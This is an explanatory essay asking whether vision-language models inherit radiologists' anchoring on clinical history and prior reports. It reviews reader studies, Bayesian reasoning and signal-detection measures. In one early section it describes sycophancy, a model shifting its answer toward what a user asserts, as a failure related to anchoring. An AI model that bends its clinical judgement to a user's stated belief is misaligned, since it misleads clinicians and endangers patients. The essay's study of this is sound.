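# Do AI Models Inherit Radiologists' Anchoring on Prior Clinical Context?

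## When relying on clinical context is an error

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, rarely see an image without accompanying text, such as the reason for the scan, reports on earlier scans, and sometimes a colleague's draft. This clinical context usually makes their readings more accurate, but it can also lead them to a wrong answer that the image alone would not have suggested. AI models that take images and text together show something similar. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) found that text dominated such models' decisions on chest X-rays even when the image held the evidence. We need a standard for when relying on the text is a mistake before we can ask whether the models got this from people, since radiologists who ignored a patient's history would do their job worse.

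### The image and the text around it

An examination starts with a request from the referrer, usually the doctor treating the patient. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) describes two routes for the request in Australian practice. It goes either to the radiographer, who takes the images and passes everything on to the radiologist, or straight to the radiologist, who first decides how to image the patient. The main part of the request is the indication, the referrer's reason for the examination, which often includes a suspected diagnosis ("cough and fever, pneumonia?"). The hospital's records add earlier images and prior reports, the written interpretations of earlier examinations. There may also be a preliminary note, a draft reading of the current examination by a trainee or a machine.

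These texts deserve different amounts of trust, and the reader often cannot tell how much to trust each one. In *MC-CXR*, a benchmark for models that read chest X-rays, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) note that context can be accurate and useful, but can also be out of date, badly summarised or about a different patient.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text written mostly by people. Developers then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests and answers. *Decoding large language models for radiology* gives the example of Radiology-GPT, whose developers trained it to write a report's impression (the radiologist's short conclusion) from the findings section.

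A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes how training on pairs of images and descriptions brings these into a common space with the numbers that represent words. The model can then use a chest X-ray and last year's report in the same calculation, but its design doesn't determine which should prevail when the X-ray and the report disagree.

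### Anchoring and its neighbours

The standard account of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate by adjusting an initial value, and Tversky and Kahneman showed that they typically adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

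The starting value can also be a person's own unfinished work. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Those who saw the sum written from 1 upwards gave a median of 512, and those who saw it from 8 downwards gave 2,250. (The answer is 40,320.)

Radiologists can anchor on their own early impressions or on information they are given, and the literature names these biases inconsistently. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* uses "anchoring" for fixing on one's own early impression and "framing" for being swayed by the request. For example, a reader told of a "probable Crohn's disease" attributes a bowel mass to Crohn's and discounts cancer. *Why we still miss breast cancers* instead traces anchoring largely to overreliance on previous reports. A broad definition works better for comparing people with models. Anchoring in this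 sense means giving early or supplied information more weight than its reliability warrants, so that the final judgement stays too close to it.

Confirmation bias affects which evidence a person looks for, while anchoring affects how much weight they give it. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia and then looks only for signs of pneumonia shows confirmation bias. The two often occur in sequence. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes how a doctor anchors on an early feature and then spends the remaining time collecting support for it.

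Satisfaction of report, a narrower error than anchoring, means repeating an earlier report's conclusion that the reader would not have reached from the image alone. *Let us talk about mistakes* also calls this "alliterative bias", but *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) news article, uses that term for being swayed by information that merely sounds like the correct diagnosis. The name a study gives a bias is therefore not a reliable guide to what the study measured.

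Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to believe. Lee and colleagues treat it as related to the failure they measure, because in both cases an outside statement controls an answer that it should not. A sycophantic model should shift further towards a diagnosis when the user asserts it than when the same words appear in an old report, whereas anchoring does not require a user to please. The nearest human equivalent is probably what RSNA lists as "blind obedience", accepting the referrer's diagnosis without analysing the images independently.

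### Bayes' rule as the yardstick

The wheel of fortune makes anchoring easy to spot because its number was worthless, so any movement towards it was an error. An indication is not worthless. The question is how far a reader should move, and Bayes' rule answers it. Johnson (2017), in *Using Bayes’ rule in diagnostic testing*, recommends working in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

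post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The pretest odds are the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the reading favours disease. For a positive reading, it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), where sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the reader calls positive and specificity is the share of healthy patients the reader calls negative.

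Take a reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity who has looked at the image without the history. A positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. What it means for the patient depends on the history:

| Chance of disease implied by the history | Pretest odds | Odds after a positive reading | Chance after a positive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 5.3 | 84% |

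The same reading of the same image should give one patient a 30% probability of disease and the other 84%, because their clinical contexts differ. A 54-percentage-point difference between someone's estimates for these two patients is therefore not an error.

Ignoring the history would be a mistake that can harm patients. Johnson describes a young woman with breathlessness and no risk factors, whose chance of a clot in the lung was about 2%. A positive result on a D-dimer, a blood test that gives many false alarms, raises that chance only to about 3.4%. In one such case, the doctors did a CT scan, the reader reported clots, and the patient received a blood thinner and bled into the brain. A later review disputed the CT reading.

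Relying on the clinical history becomes anchoring when the history shifts a reader's estimate more than its reliability warrants. Suppose a clerical fault attaches another patient's indication half the time. If an indication implying a 40% chance of disease is the patient's own, the chance is 40%; if it belongs to someone else, the chance is 5%. The reader should start from the average, 22.5%, which a positive reading raises to 70%. A reader who still answers 84%, as if the indication were certain to be the patient's own, is 14 points too high.

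The correct estimate also depends on how accurately the reader interprets images. If the history implies a 40% chance of disease and the image looks normal, the reader above should lower the estimate to 13%. A reader with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity should lower it only to 31%, because that reader's "normal" is weak evidence. An answer of 31% would therefore show anchoring in the better reader but not in the weaker one. Similarly, a VLM that can hardly interpret the film should rely on the text, and its errors when the text is false do not by themselves show that it weighs text badly.

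### Seeing better, or calling "abnormal" more readily

Clinical history can change a reading by shifting the reader's threshold for calling an image abnormal or by improving the reader's ability to tell diseased images from normal ones. Signal-detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that every image gives the reader some strength of evidence for disease. Diseased images give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reader needs a threshold above which to say "abnormal". Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Better discrimination reduces the overlap, so the reader can catch more disease without extra false alarms. Detection theorists also call discrimination "sensitivity" (d′), but "discrimination" avoids confusion with the share of diseased patients caught, which is also called sensitivity. A receiver operating characteristic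 (ROC) curve plots the disease caught against the false alarms at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the reader along one curve, while better discrimination moves the reader to a higher one.

Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, found something close to a pure threshold shift in a British emergency department. Radiographers first put a red dot on X-rays they thought were abnormal. Junior doctors, who knew what the dot meant, then made 967 readings of their own. A radiologist later judged 77% of the dotted X-rays abnormal, compared with 13% of the others. When there was a dot, the doctors correctly identified 95.8% of abnormal X-rays but correctly cleared only 56.0% of normal ones. Without a dot, those figures were 78.3% and 92.3%. The likelihood ratio of a positive reading was 10.2 without the dot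 and 2.2 with it.

Yet the diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well a reader separates the two groups regardless of threshold, hardly differed, at 37.3 with the dot and 36.1 without. The doctors appear to have become more willing to call an X-ray abnormal, but no better at telling abnormal from normal. The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because the 95% confidence interval for the 37.3 runs from 3.6 to 101.3. The X-rays also differed. A fracture that a radiographer has already spotted is probably easier to see, and Willis accepts that a different mix of patients could explain part of the result.

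A reader can lower the threshold for calling an image abnormal without being biased. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the reader should say "abnormal" once disease is more likely than not. This requires a likelihood ratio of 19 from the image when the history implies a 5% chance of disease, but only 1.5 when it implies a 40% chance. In these terms, anchoring means shifting the threshold further than the history justifies.

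Comparing readings with and without history may not, by itself, show whether readers saw more on the film or just used the history to reach a diagnosis. In the earlier studies reviewed in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992), the history always agreed with the final diagnosis, so a reader who factored it into the verdict would have scored better even without seeing anything new on the film.

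*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes a fairer comparison, which combines the history with the reading in both arms before comparing their accuracy. It applies this method to breast ultrasound, read with or without the patient's earlier mammogram on view. When only the readings were compared, having the mammogram on view gave a 4.6% advantage in the area under the ROC curve, a summary of accuracy across all thresholds. The differences were much smaller once the mammogram's findings were included in both arms. Most of the apparent gain came from information that the treating doctor could have added anyway.

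### Counting the history twice

Either the radiologist or the referrer has to combine the clinical history with the image findings. An article in HealthManagement (2014) argues that radiologists can give a correct post-test probability only if the referrer supplies the complete pretest probability. Alternatively, the radiologist can report only what the image shows and let the referrer combine it with the history. If both of them factor in the history, it is counted twice.

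In the worked example, the history raises the chance of disease from 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 12.7. A radiologist who knows the history and weighs it correctly reports an 84% chance of disease. If the referrer assumes that figure is based on the image alone and applies the history again, the odds rise by another factor of 12.7 and the chance becomes 98.5%. This double counting gives the history too much weight, even though neither doctor has anchored.

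Reporting only the visible features does not fully remove the influence of the clinical history. Norman and colleagues gave radiologists difficult chest films of small children, with invented histories that suggested either bronchiolitis (an infection of the small airways) or a healthy child. The history changed both how likely the radiologists thought the disease was and which features they reported. A referrer who reads "hyperinflation" in such a report may take it for new evidence, although it partly reflects the referrer's own suspicion.

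Doctors also often combine a pretest probability tailored to the patient with a sensitivity and specificity that are not, as Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025) point out in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*. The calculation is then correct only if, among patients with the same disease status, the test result does not depend on the patient's other characteristics. It usually does depend on them, if only because severe disease is easier to detect. The red dots show how large the error can be when the test is a person who knows the context. When the junior doctors called a dotted X-ray abnormal, they were right in 159 of 181 cases, or 88%. Applying the likelihood ratio from undotted X-rays to the 77% pretest probability would have given 97%.

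The same thing can happen when one model's output feeds another. If one model drafts a preliminary note after seeing the indication, and a second model receives both, the two texts provide less evidence than two independent texts would, because the note already draws on the indication. Tversky and Kahneman described this problem in people, who are more confident when their inputs agree, even though inputs agree most when they are redundant and add the least information.

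### Three meanings of "inherit"

The claim that models inherit radiologists' anchoring can mean that the two behave alike. To show this, a study must give both the same cases with the same misleading context. It must then measure how far the context shifts each reader's answers beyond what the text's reliability and the reader's own skill at reading the images would justify, rather than just count wrong answers.

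"Inherit" can also mean that the behaviour has the same cause, or, as the word ordinarily implies, that people passed it on. Similar answers do not establish this. Suppose again that the history implies 40% and the image looks normal, so that the correct answer is 13%. A reader who gives the image half its proper weight (on the logarithm of the odds) answers 24%. So does a reader who weighs the image correctly but gives the history about 1.3 times its proper weight, so the answer alone does not show which error occurred. A model might pick up its habit from human text in pretraining, learn to go along with users in instruction tuning, or read images poorly. Only the first of these is inheritance in the strict sense.

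Finally, the claim that models inherit anchoring can mean that the same remedies work for radiologists and models. Hospitals would care most about this version. It needs its own trials, because a debiasing method can work for both for different reasons. For example, withholding the prior report until the reader has committed to an answer should help both a radiologist who anchors and a model that defers to its user, so success with both would be little evidence of a shared cause.

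## Measuring what clinical history does to radiologists

In the standard experiment, radiologists read the same images twice, once with the clinical history and once without. Weeks or months usually pass between readings so that the radiologists forget the images. The readers and images stay the same, so any difference in accuracy should come from the history. Castillo and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of how clinical information affects radiology reports, and 16 used some version of this design.

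Song, Song and colleagues, in *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (1992), ran a typical study using X-rays of 109 patients, about half of them normal. Six trainees and two qualified radiologists, working in pairs, read the X-rays without history and, a month later, with the request and the patient's chart. They rated their confidence on a six-point scale. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 to 0.84. This area is the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

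### What reading twice can miss

Radiologists who read the same images twice might remember them. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, found only one study designed to test this. Eight radiologists reread mammograms that they had interpreted in their own clinics 14 to 36 months earlier. Seven recognised none of them, and the eighth recognised one and then misread it. Memory is probably a minor problem after a gap that long, but in one CT study in Castillo and colleagues' review, the second reading came 30 minutes after the first.

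A bigger problem is that Song and colleagues always gave the history second, so any benefit of practice counts as a benefit of the history. *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs* (Rickett, Finlay and Jagger, 1992) avoided this problem. Two emergency doctors and five radiologists read 50 sets of X-rays, 30 of them with subtle fractures, and were given the history and the exact site of the injury for half the sets. Six months later, they read the sets again with those details supplied for the other half. Accuracy was 80.3% with the history and 72.3% without it, so practice can't account for the whole benefit.

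Disease also tends to be far more common in test sets than in clinics, which matters when a study reports only overall accuracy. Suppose the history makes readers more willing to call an image abnormal, so they catch an extra 10% of the diseased patients and raise false alarms for an extra 10% of the healthy ones. Accuracy then rises by 2 percentage points if 60% of the images show disease, as in the fracture study, but falls by 8 points if 10% do. Only three of the 16 accuracy studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed reported both sensitivity and specificity. Six others used ROC curves, which don't have this problem.

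*Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (Test, Shah and colleagues, 2013) points out that many of these studies define accuracy as agreement with the final report in the patient's record, or with the radiologists who chose the cases. The radiologist who wrote the final report had usually seen the request. A second radiologist who sees the same request will tend to agree with the first, even where the request misled them both.

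Finally, radiologists change their minds without any new information. Norman and colleagues asked three leading paediatric radiologists to check 50 chest X-rays for five features of bronchiolitis, twice, a week apart, with no history either time. In half of the 150 pairs of readings, the radiologist changed the call on at least three of the five features. All five changed in 16 pairs, and in 14 of those they changed in the same direction. If the changes had been independent, that would have happened in about one pair. The radiologists seem to have formed an overall impression and fitted the features to it, although nobody had asked them for a diagnosis. So a study that counts how many reports change after readers learn the history needs a control group that rereads without it. Castillo and colleagues found a control group of any kind in only one of the studies they reviewed.

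### What a true history adds

Three systematic reviews nevertheless favour giving radiologists the history. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, found 16 articles that compared the same readers with and without clinical information. Having it improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly. Castillo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from studies with a median quality score of 4 out of 9. The latest review, by Yapp, Brennan and Ekpo, covered 22 studies. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, performance improved with the history in 15, did not change significantly in six and declined in one.

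These three confirmations are not independent. Thirteen of the 20 studies in Castillo and colleagues' review appeared before Loy and Irwig finished their search, so the reviews probably share much of their evidence. Loy and Irwig also found that the benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' actual histories than in the six that used invented ones, perhaps because experimenters can make invented histories as suggestive as they like. The largest gain in sensitivity that Castillo and colleagues list comes from Doubilet and Herman (1981), a study of seven cases in which readers caught 38% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays with an unrelated history and 84% with a suggestive one.

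Some of the benefit does seem to be better discrimination. In a study by Sarwar and colleagues, which Castillo and colleagues include, seven readers looked at 226 foot X-rays with a written history and later with a drawing that marked where the patient had pain. Their sensitivity for subtle fractures rose from 67% to 73%, and their specificity went from 93% to 94%. If they had only lowered their threshold for calling a fracture, their specificity would have fallen. Berbaum and colleagues found in 1994 that a history helped only if readers had it before they looked at the images, which also suggests that the history guides their search.

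*Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (Schön, Sinzig et al., 2022) found a similar pattern in CT scans of 64 patients with cancer and 20 without. When three radiologists had the request, their sensitivity for the primary tumour rose from 73% to 83% and their specificity from 92% to 98%. The least experienced radiologist gained the most. The paper concludes that clinical information does not cause overcalling (reporting disease that isn't there) in cancer imaging. This seems too strong, because the researchers had removed suspected diagnoses from the requests, and those are the part most likely to cause overcalling. The specificity figures are also based on only 20 patients.

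A more general history may help less. In a 1990 study, which Castillo and colleagues cite under Cooperstein's name and others under Good's, five readers interpreted 247 chest X-rays with and without the history. The history made no significant difference for any of the three conditions compared: interstitial disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), lung nodules and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). Castillo and colleagues suggest that it was too general to help.

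The best-known result on stroke does not isolate the effect of clinical history, because the scans with and without a mention of stroke came from different patients. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared the reports on 561 head CTs with the patients' final diagnoses. Castillo and colleagues give the accuracy as 59% when the request mentioned stroke and 47% when it did not, while Schön and colleagues give 58% and 47% for the same study. A doctor who writes "stroke" on a request probably has a patient with plainer symptoms, and perhaps a larger stroke that is easier to see. When von Kummer and colleagues told six readers which side of the patient's body was weak, it made no significant difference to how they read 45 head CTs. *Effect of Clinical History on Interpretation of Computed Tomography for Acute Stroke* (Hung, Finn and colleagues, 2019) also reports similar findings with and without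 a detailed history.

Clinical history can also change radiologists' readings in opposite directions, and averaging can cancel these changes out. Test and colleagues had six radiologists read 100 chest X-rays of children with suspected pneumonia, first without the history and six months later with it. With the history, three became more likely to report an alveolar infiltrate, the finding that most suggests bacterial pneumonia, and two became less likely. Each radiologist changed their answer on this finding for 6 to 19 of the X-rays. After reading that one boy had a cough, difficulty breathing and crackles at the base of the left lung, five of the six changed their answer, but one of those five changed from "infiltrate" to "no infiltrate".

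### When the history is wrong

None of this shows how far radiologists would follow a false history, because the histories in most of these studies were true. A radiologist who trusts the history too much will still score well when it is true. Studies need to include some false histories to separate the bias from the benefit.

In Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), in *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists*, the wrong histories arose by accident. Three consultants reported CT scans of 50 consecutive patients, with two of the consultants reading each scan, before and after they learned the clinical information. Of the 100 reports, 19 changed. Leslie and colleagues could check 15 of these against what later happened to the patient, and McBee and McBee (2024), in *The Importance of Providing Clinical History for Radiology Studies*, break them down as follows:

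| Clinical information | Report became more accurate | Report became less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 3 |

Later accounts misreport this result. Castillo and colleagues' table lists three of five reports as getting worse when the information was incorrect. In fact, five reports got worse, and the information was incorrect for three of those. They also write that 38% of the reports changed, apparently because they divided 19 by the 50 patients instead of the 100 reports.

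If false information did no more harm than true information, there would be only about a 2% chance that all three reports with false information would be among the five that got worse. So the link between false information and worse reports is probably real, but the three reports may come from as few as two patients. The table also doesn't show how often false information misleads a radiologist, because it leaves out every report that false information did not change.

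Norman and colleagues deliberately supplied false histories with some of 50 chest X-rays of small children. Four experts rated how likely bronchiolitis was and marked which of its five features they saw. The 24 clear X-rays always came with a true history, since a false one might have revealed the experiment. The 26 difficult ones came from 14 healthy children and 12 with bronchiolitis. Half of the readings of these X-rays came with the history "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (fast breathing), and the other half with "preoperative screen in a well child".

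The history moved the experts' diagnosis by between half a point and one point on a six-point scale. It also changed what they reported seeing:

| Difficult X-rays | Features reported, bronchiolitis history | Features reported, healthy history |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy children | 28% | 14% |
| Children with bronchiolitis | 32% | 34% |

On the X-rays of healthy children, the experts reported twice as many features when they believed the child was ill. *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Babcook, Norman and Coblentz, 1993) appears to describe the same experiment for an audience of radiologists, and adds that the readers were also more confident. It concludes that the history changes how radiologists interpret features, to the point where they apparently see features on normal X-rays. A false "well child" history did not make the experts report fewer features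 on the X-rays of sick children.

That contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. The effect of history differed significantly between the two kinds of X-ray in one of the statistical analyses but not in another. The experiment also had no readings of these X-rays without a history under the same conditions, so the 14% could mean that the healthy history correctly led the experts to report fewer features, rather than that the bronchiolitis history led them to report more. The whole gap on the healthy children's X-rays is about 20 extra calls by four people.

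The change in the experts' diagnoses is not clearly anchoring, because relying on the history was reasonable given what they could have known. Across all 50 X-rays, the bronchiolitis history accompanied 75% of the sick children and 27% of the healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Among the difficult X-rays alone, it accompanied half of each group and so was uninformative, but the experts had no way of knowing this. They could hardly tell the difficult X-rays apart by looking, and a sensible reader with a weak image and a usually reliable history should rely on the history.

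The change in the features is harder to defend. Norman and colleagues partly defend it by arguing that borderline signs have many harmless causes and a reader needs context to decide whether a sign is real. But when the history has influenced which features the radiologist reports, the referrer can still count that history twice.

Doubilet and Herman's small study gives a clearer sign that readers favour findings the history suggests. According to Castillo and colleagues, its readers made nine false-positive calls, and the history had suggested all nine. If the history had only made readers careless, they would also have made errors it did not suggest.

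The largest test of misleading context, a 2007 study by Bytzer described by Boone and colleagues, did not involve radiologists. In it, 129 people at a medical conference diagnosed five gastroscopy cases (views of the inside of the stomach) without knowing that they were taking part in research. Two of the cases were identical but came with different, deliberately misleading information, and only 23% of the audience gave both the same diagnosis. The effect is much bigger than any in the radiology studies, but it rests on a single pair of cases, and Boone and colleagues give no figure for how many people would have repeated their diagnosis if the information had stayed the same.

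### Expecting disease without a history

Radiologists can also form expectations from the other cases they are reading. Egglin and Feinstein (1996) called this context bias. Boone and colleagues report that six readers looked for clots in pulmonary angiograms, X-rays of the lung arteries taken after an injection of dye, without being told what proportion showed clots. The readers' sensitivity was 60% when 20% of the angiograms in a series showed clots, and 75% when 60% of them did.

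Two studies by Gur and colleagues seem to contradict this. Fourteen readers interpreted chest X-rays in sets where between 2% and 28% of the images showed a given abnormality, and the area under the ROC curve did not change significantly. But that area does not depend on where readers set their threshold, so the result is compatible with the shift that Egglin and Feinstein found. Boone and colleagues note that the studies did not examine sensitivity separately. Gur's highest proportion, 28%, was also less than half of Egglin and Feinstein's highest.

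Castillo and colleagues mention an experiment by Littlefair and colleagues in which radiologists who expected more disease called more normal images abnormal. Castillo and colleagues consider the expectations in that experiment too extreme to represent practice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, covered another experiment in which radiologists read images again with a different description. Their specificity fell in the lobe of the lung that the description concerned and rose elsewhere. Their sensitivity and specificity for whole cases did not change, so a study that scored only whole cases would have found no effect.

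### How much harm a false history does

Leslie and colleagues' study comes closest to an estimate from ordinary practice. Clinical information made at least ten of 100 reports more accurate and at least five less accurate. Another four reports changed, but nobody could check them. False information accounted for three of the five that became less accurate. Even if we treat the 100 reports as independent, the true rate of reports made less accurate by false information could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

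The rate in any hospital must also depend on how often its requests are wrong. Lacson and colleagues, whose study is included in Castillo and colleagues' review, compared 315 requests with the referrers' notes. They judged that gaps or contradictions in the request could have affected the reading in 135 cases, or 43%. This figure combines missing and contradictory information, although most radiologists would probably prefer missing information to false information.

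To compare radiologists with AI models, we would want to know what share of the images a radiologist reads correctly without any history the same radiologist gets wrong when a false history is attached. None of these studies reports that figure. Leslie and colleagues did not report how many false histories left a report unchanged. In the bronchiolitis experiment, the four experts made 52 readings with a false history, but they could barely tell those X-rays apart to begin with, so there were few reliably correct answers that the history could change.

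A better experiment would not have to be very large. If the true share is around 10%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 readings that were correct without a history, each repeated with a false history. Those readings would have to come from many radiologists, since the six in Test and colleagues' study did not all change in the same direction.

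## Measuring what earlier reports and opinions do to radiologists

A clinical history describes the patient, whereas a prior report or preliminary note gives another reader's conclusion, which a radiologist can simply adopt. Opinions are also easier to experiment with than histories, because a researcher can make one up at random, much as Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to pick numbers. The opinion then carries no information about the image.

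### A random number from an imaginary colleague

Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, did this with mammograms. They recruited 12 radiologists at a conference, half of them mammography specialists, who could each spare only a few minutes. Every trial had four steps:

1. For two seconds, a screen showed the percent chance that the next mammogram was positive for cancer. The researchers said that another radiologist had estimated it, but a computer had picked it at random between 0 and 100.
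2. The radiologist, who had not yet seen the mammogram, gave a first estimate on a slider, with no time limit.
3. The mammogram appeared for up to 0.2, 0.5, 1, 5, 10 or 60 seconds.
4. The radiologist gave a final estimate.

Half of the mammograms showed cancer. Each radiologist completed 12 trials, for a total of 144. Their first estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the random number. Their final estimates had an area under the ROC curve of 0.46, no better than guessing.

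To check whether the mammograms were just too hard to read, Branch and colleagues ran a second study with 15 other radiologists and left the number blank in half of the trials. The area under the curve was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it, so the same radiologists could find some of the cancers when they weren't given an opinion. Branch and colleagues conclude that the radiologists relied on the number and disregarded the evidence in the film.

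### How much of this was a mistake

The correlation of 0.68 is weak evidence of anchoring, although it is the result that Branch and colleagues chose their sample size to detect. When the radiologists gave their first estimates, they had seen only the number, which they believed came from a colleague. Unlike the people who watched the wheel of fortune, they had good reason to trust their number, and repeating it was sensible. Radiologists who trusted it completely would have repeated it exactly, so a correlation of 0.68 suggests some scepticism.

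The final estimates matter more, but one of the paper's arguments about them fails. Branch and colleagues found that the higher the first estimate was, the more the radiologist then lowered it, and they read this as adjustment from an anchor. But a radiologist who forgot the first estimate and judged by the film alone would show the same pattern even more strongly. After a first estimate of 95%, for example, almost any fresh judgement would be lower.

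The second study offers better evidence (± is one standard error):

| | With the number | Without the number |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Extra points in the final estimate when the film showed cancer | 0.5 ± 4.6 | 9.2 ± 5.8 |
| Rise in the final estimate per 10-point rise in the first | 4.8 ± 1.1 | 3.4 ± 1.9 |

With the number, the final estimates moved about half as far as the first estimates did and barely distinguished cancers from other films. But the radiologists may have relied on their first estimates almost as much without the number, since 4.8 and 3.4 are too close to tell apart. Making people commit to a figure before they see the film could cause some of this reliance by itself. The 9.2 points are not significantly different from zero either. The drop in the area under the curve is the strongest result. If all the trials were independent, a drop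 that large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 experiments.

Some of that drop would occur even in an unbiased reader. Suppose a radiologist believes the number, uses it as the pretest probability, reads the film with the skill that gives 0.71, and combines the two correctly by Bayes' rule. Because the number is random, it adds only noise. If the numbers are evenly spread and the usual assumptions of signal-detection theory hold, the area under the curve falls to about 0.59. So believing a false statement about where the number came from would explain roughly half of the fall from 0.71 to 0.48.

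The other half would be anchoring, if it is real. With only 90 trials in each condition, the 95% confidence interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.36 to 0.60, which just includes 0.59. The first study's 0.46 makes the case stronger, but that study had no trials without a number, and half of its films were on screen for a second or less. A radiologist who gets a fifth of a second with a film ought to lean on a colleague who presumably had longer. (Branch and colleagues found no significant effect of viewing time, though a study this small could easily miss one.)

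The experiment also differs from practice in ways that probably enlarge the effect. Each radiologist in the second study saw only six numbers, too few to discover that they were worthless. In real screening, well under 1% of mammograms show cancer, so a colleague's estimate of 70% would be rare and would prompt a careful look. Branch and colleagues call the result a "boundary condition", meaning it shows what can happen at the extreme, and they expect subtler effects in most settings. They also pooled everyone's answers to draw the ROC curves, so we can't tell from the curves whether all the radiologists followed the number somewhat or a few followed it completely.

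### Adding a real report to a reading

Real reports, unlike random numbers, are usually right. Aideyan and colleagues (1995), in *Influence of Prior Radiologic Information on the Interpretation of Radiographic Examinations*, studied how earlier reports affect radiologists' ordinary work. Thirty-five radiologists read 311 X-ray cases, first with only the request. In the same sitting, they then received the patient's earlier films and earlier written reports, one after the other in random order.

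| Order | Diagnosis changed at second reading | Diagnosis changed at third reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, then films | 14% | 9% |
| Films, then reports | 11% | 5% |

Most of the changes made the diagnosis more specific, and the radiologists became more confident at each step. Radiologists who had already read the old reports still made new observations in 19.9% of cases when the old films arrived, compared with 16.9% for those who received the films first.

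This design makes anchoring on a report less likely than it is in practice, because the radiologists always committed to a reading before they saw the report. The study also counts changes without checking whether they were correct, so a radiologist who dropped a correct diagnosis to agree with a mistaken report would count the same as one who used the report to correct an error. Some of the changes may also have happened without new information, since Norman and colleagues found that radiologists sometimes change their readings when they reread films, and this study had no one reread a film without new information for comparison.

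Earlier images have clearer benefits than earlier reports. Imaging Technology News describes an experiment in which 12 screening radiologists read 160 mammograms and performed significantly better when they had the previous mammograms. Access to these might cut unnecessary recalls by up to 44%. *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology* summarises work by Berbaum and colleagues in which old images helped more than old reports. The radiologists used the reports mainly for the patient's history and the previous radiologist's opinion. With an old image, radiologists can judge for themselves what has changed instead of relying on the judgement in a report, which may be mistaken.

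### When the same error appears twice

Radiologists do repeat each other's mistakes. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has written extensively about malpractice, wrote about this problem in *Alliterative Errors* (2000). Lawsuits can show that such errors happen and cause harm, but they're a poor guide to how often, because cases where a prior report helped don't lead to lawsuits.

*An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a typical case, in which radiologists misjudged the same round, clearly visible structure on three successive chest X-rays. According to the article, the first error may have been a simple misjudgement, but the second and third more likely came from reliance on the earlier reports. Its main evidence for this is that the error recurred.

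The most widely quoted count comes from *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014). Kim and Mansfield reviewed 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses at a US Army medical centre, identified 1,269 errors, and assigned causes by consensus. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they attributed 6% of the errors to satisfaction of report, in which a radiologist trusts an earlier report, and 5% to failure to consult the patient's earlier images.

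The 6% is a share of errors, and most cases contained more than one type of error. In the same data, *Let us talk about mistakes* reports under-reading (failing to report a visible abnormality) in 82% of cases, while *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports it as 42% of errors. Satisfaction of report could have played a part in up to 12% of cases. Neither the 6% nor the 12% is the chance that a radiologist who reads a mistaken report will repeat the mistake. Calculating that would require knowing how many mistaken reports later radiologists corrected, and a collection of delayed diagnoses leaves out the ones they corrected promptly.

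AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, adds that radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 196 of the 656 cases. Kim and Mansfield blamed the earlier report for 6% of the 1,269 errors, or about 76. Even if each of those errors belonged to a different one of the 196 cases, they would account for only 39% of the repeated misses, so Kim and Mansfield evidently thought that most had other causes.

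### Why repetition is weak evidence of anchoring

To identify a case of satisfaction of report, a reviewer has to know what the radiologist would have written without the earlier report, and the records don't contain that. They may not show whether the radiologist read the earlier report either. *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology* notes that quality meetings generally assume radiologists did not consult a document they did not cite, and questions whether that assumption is safe.

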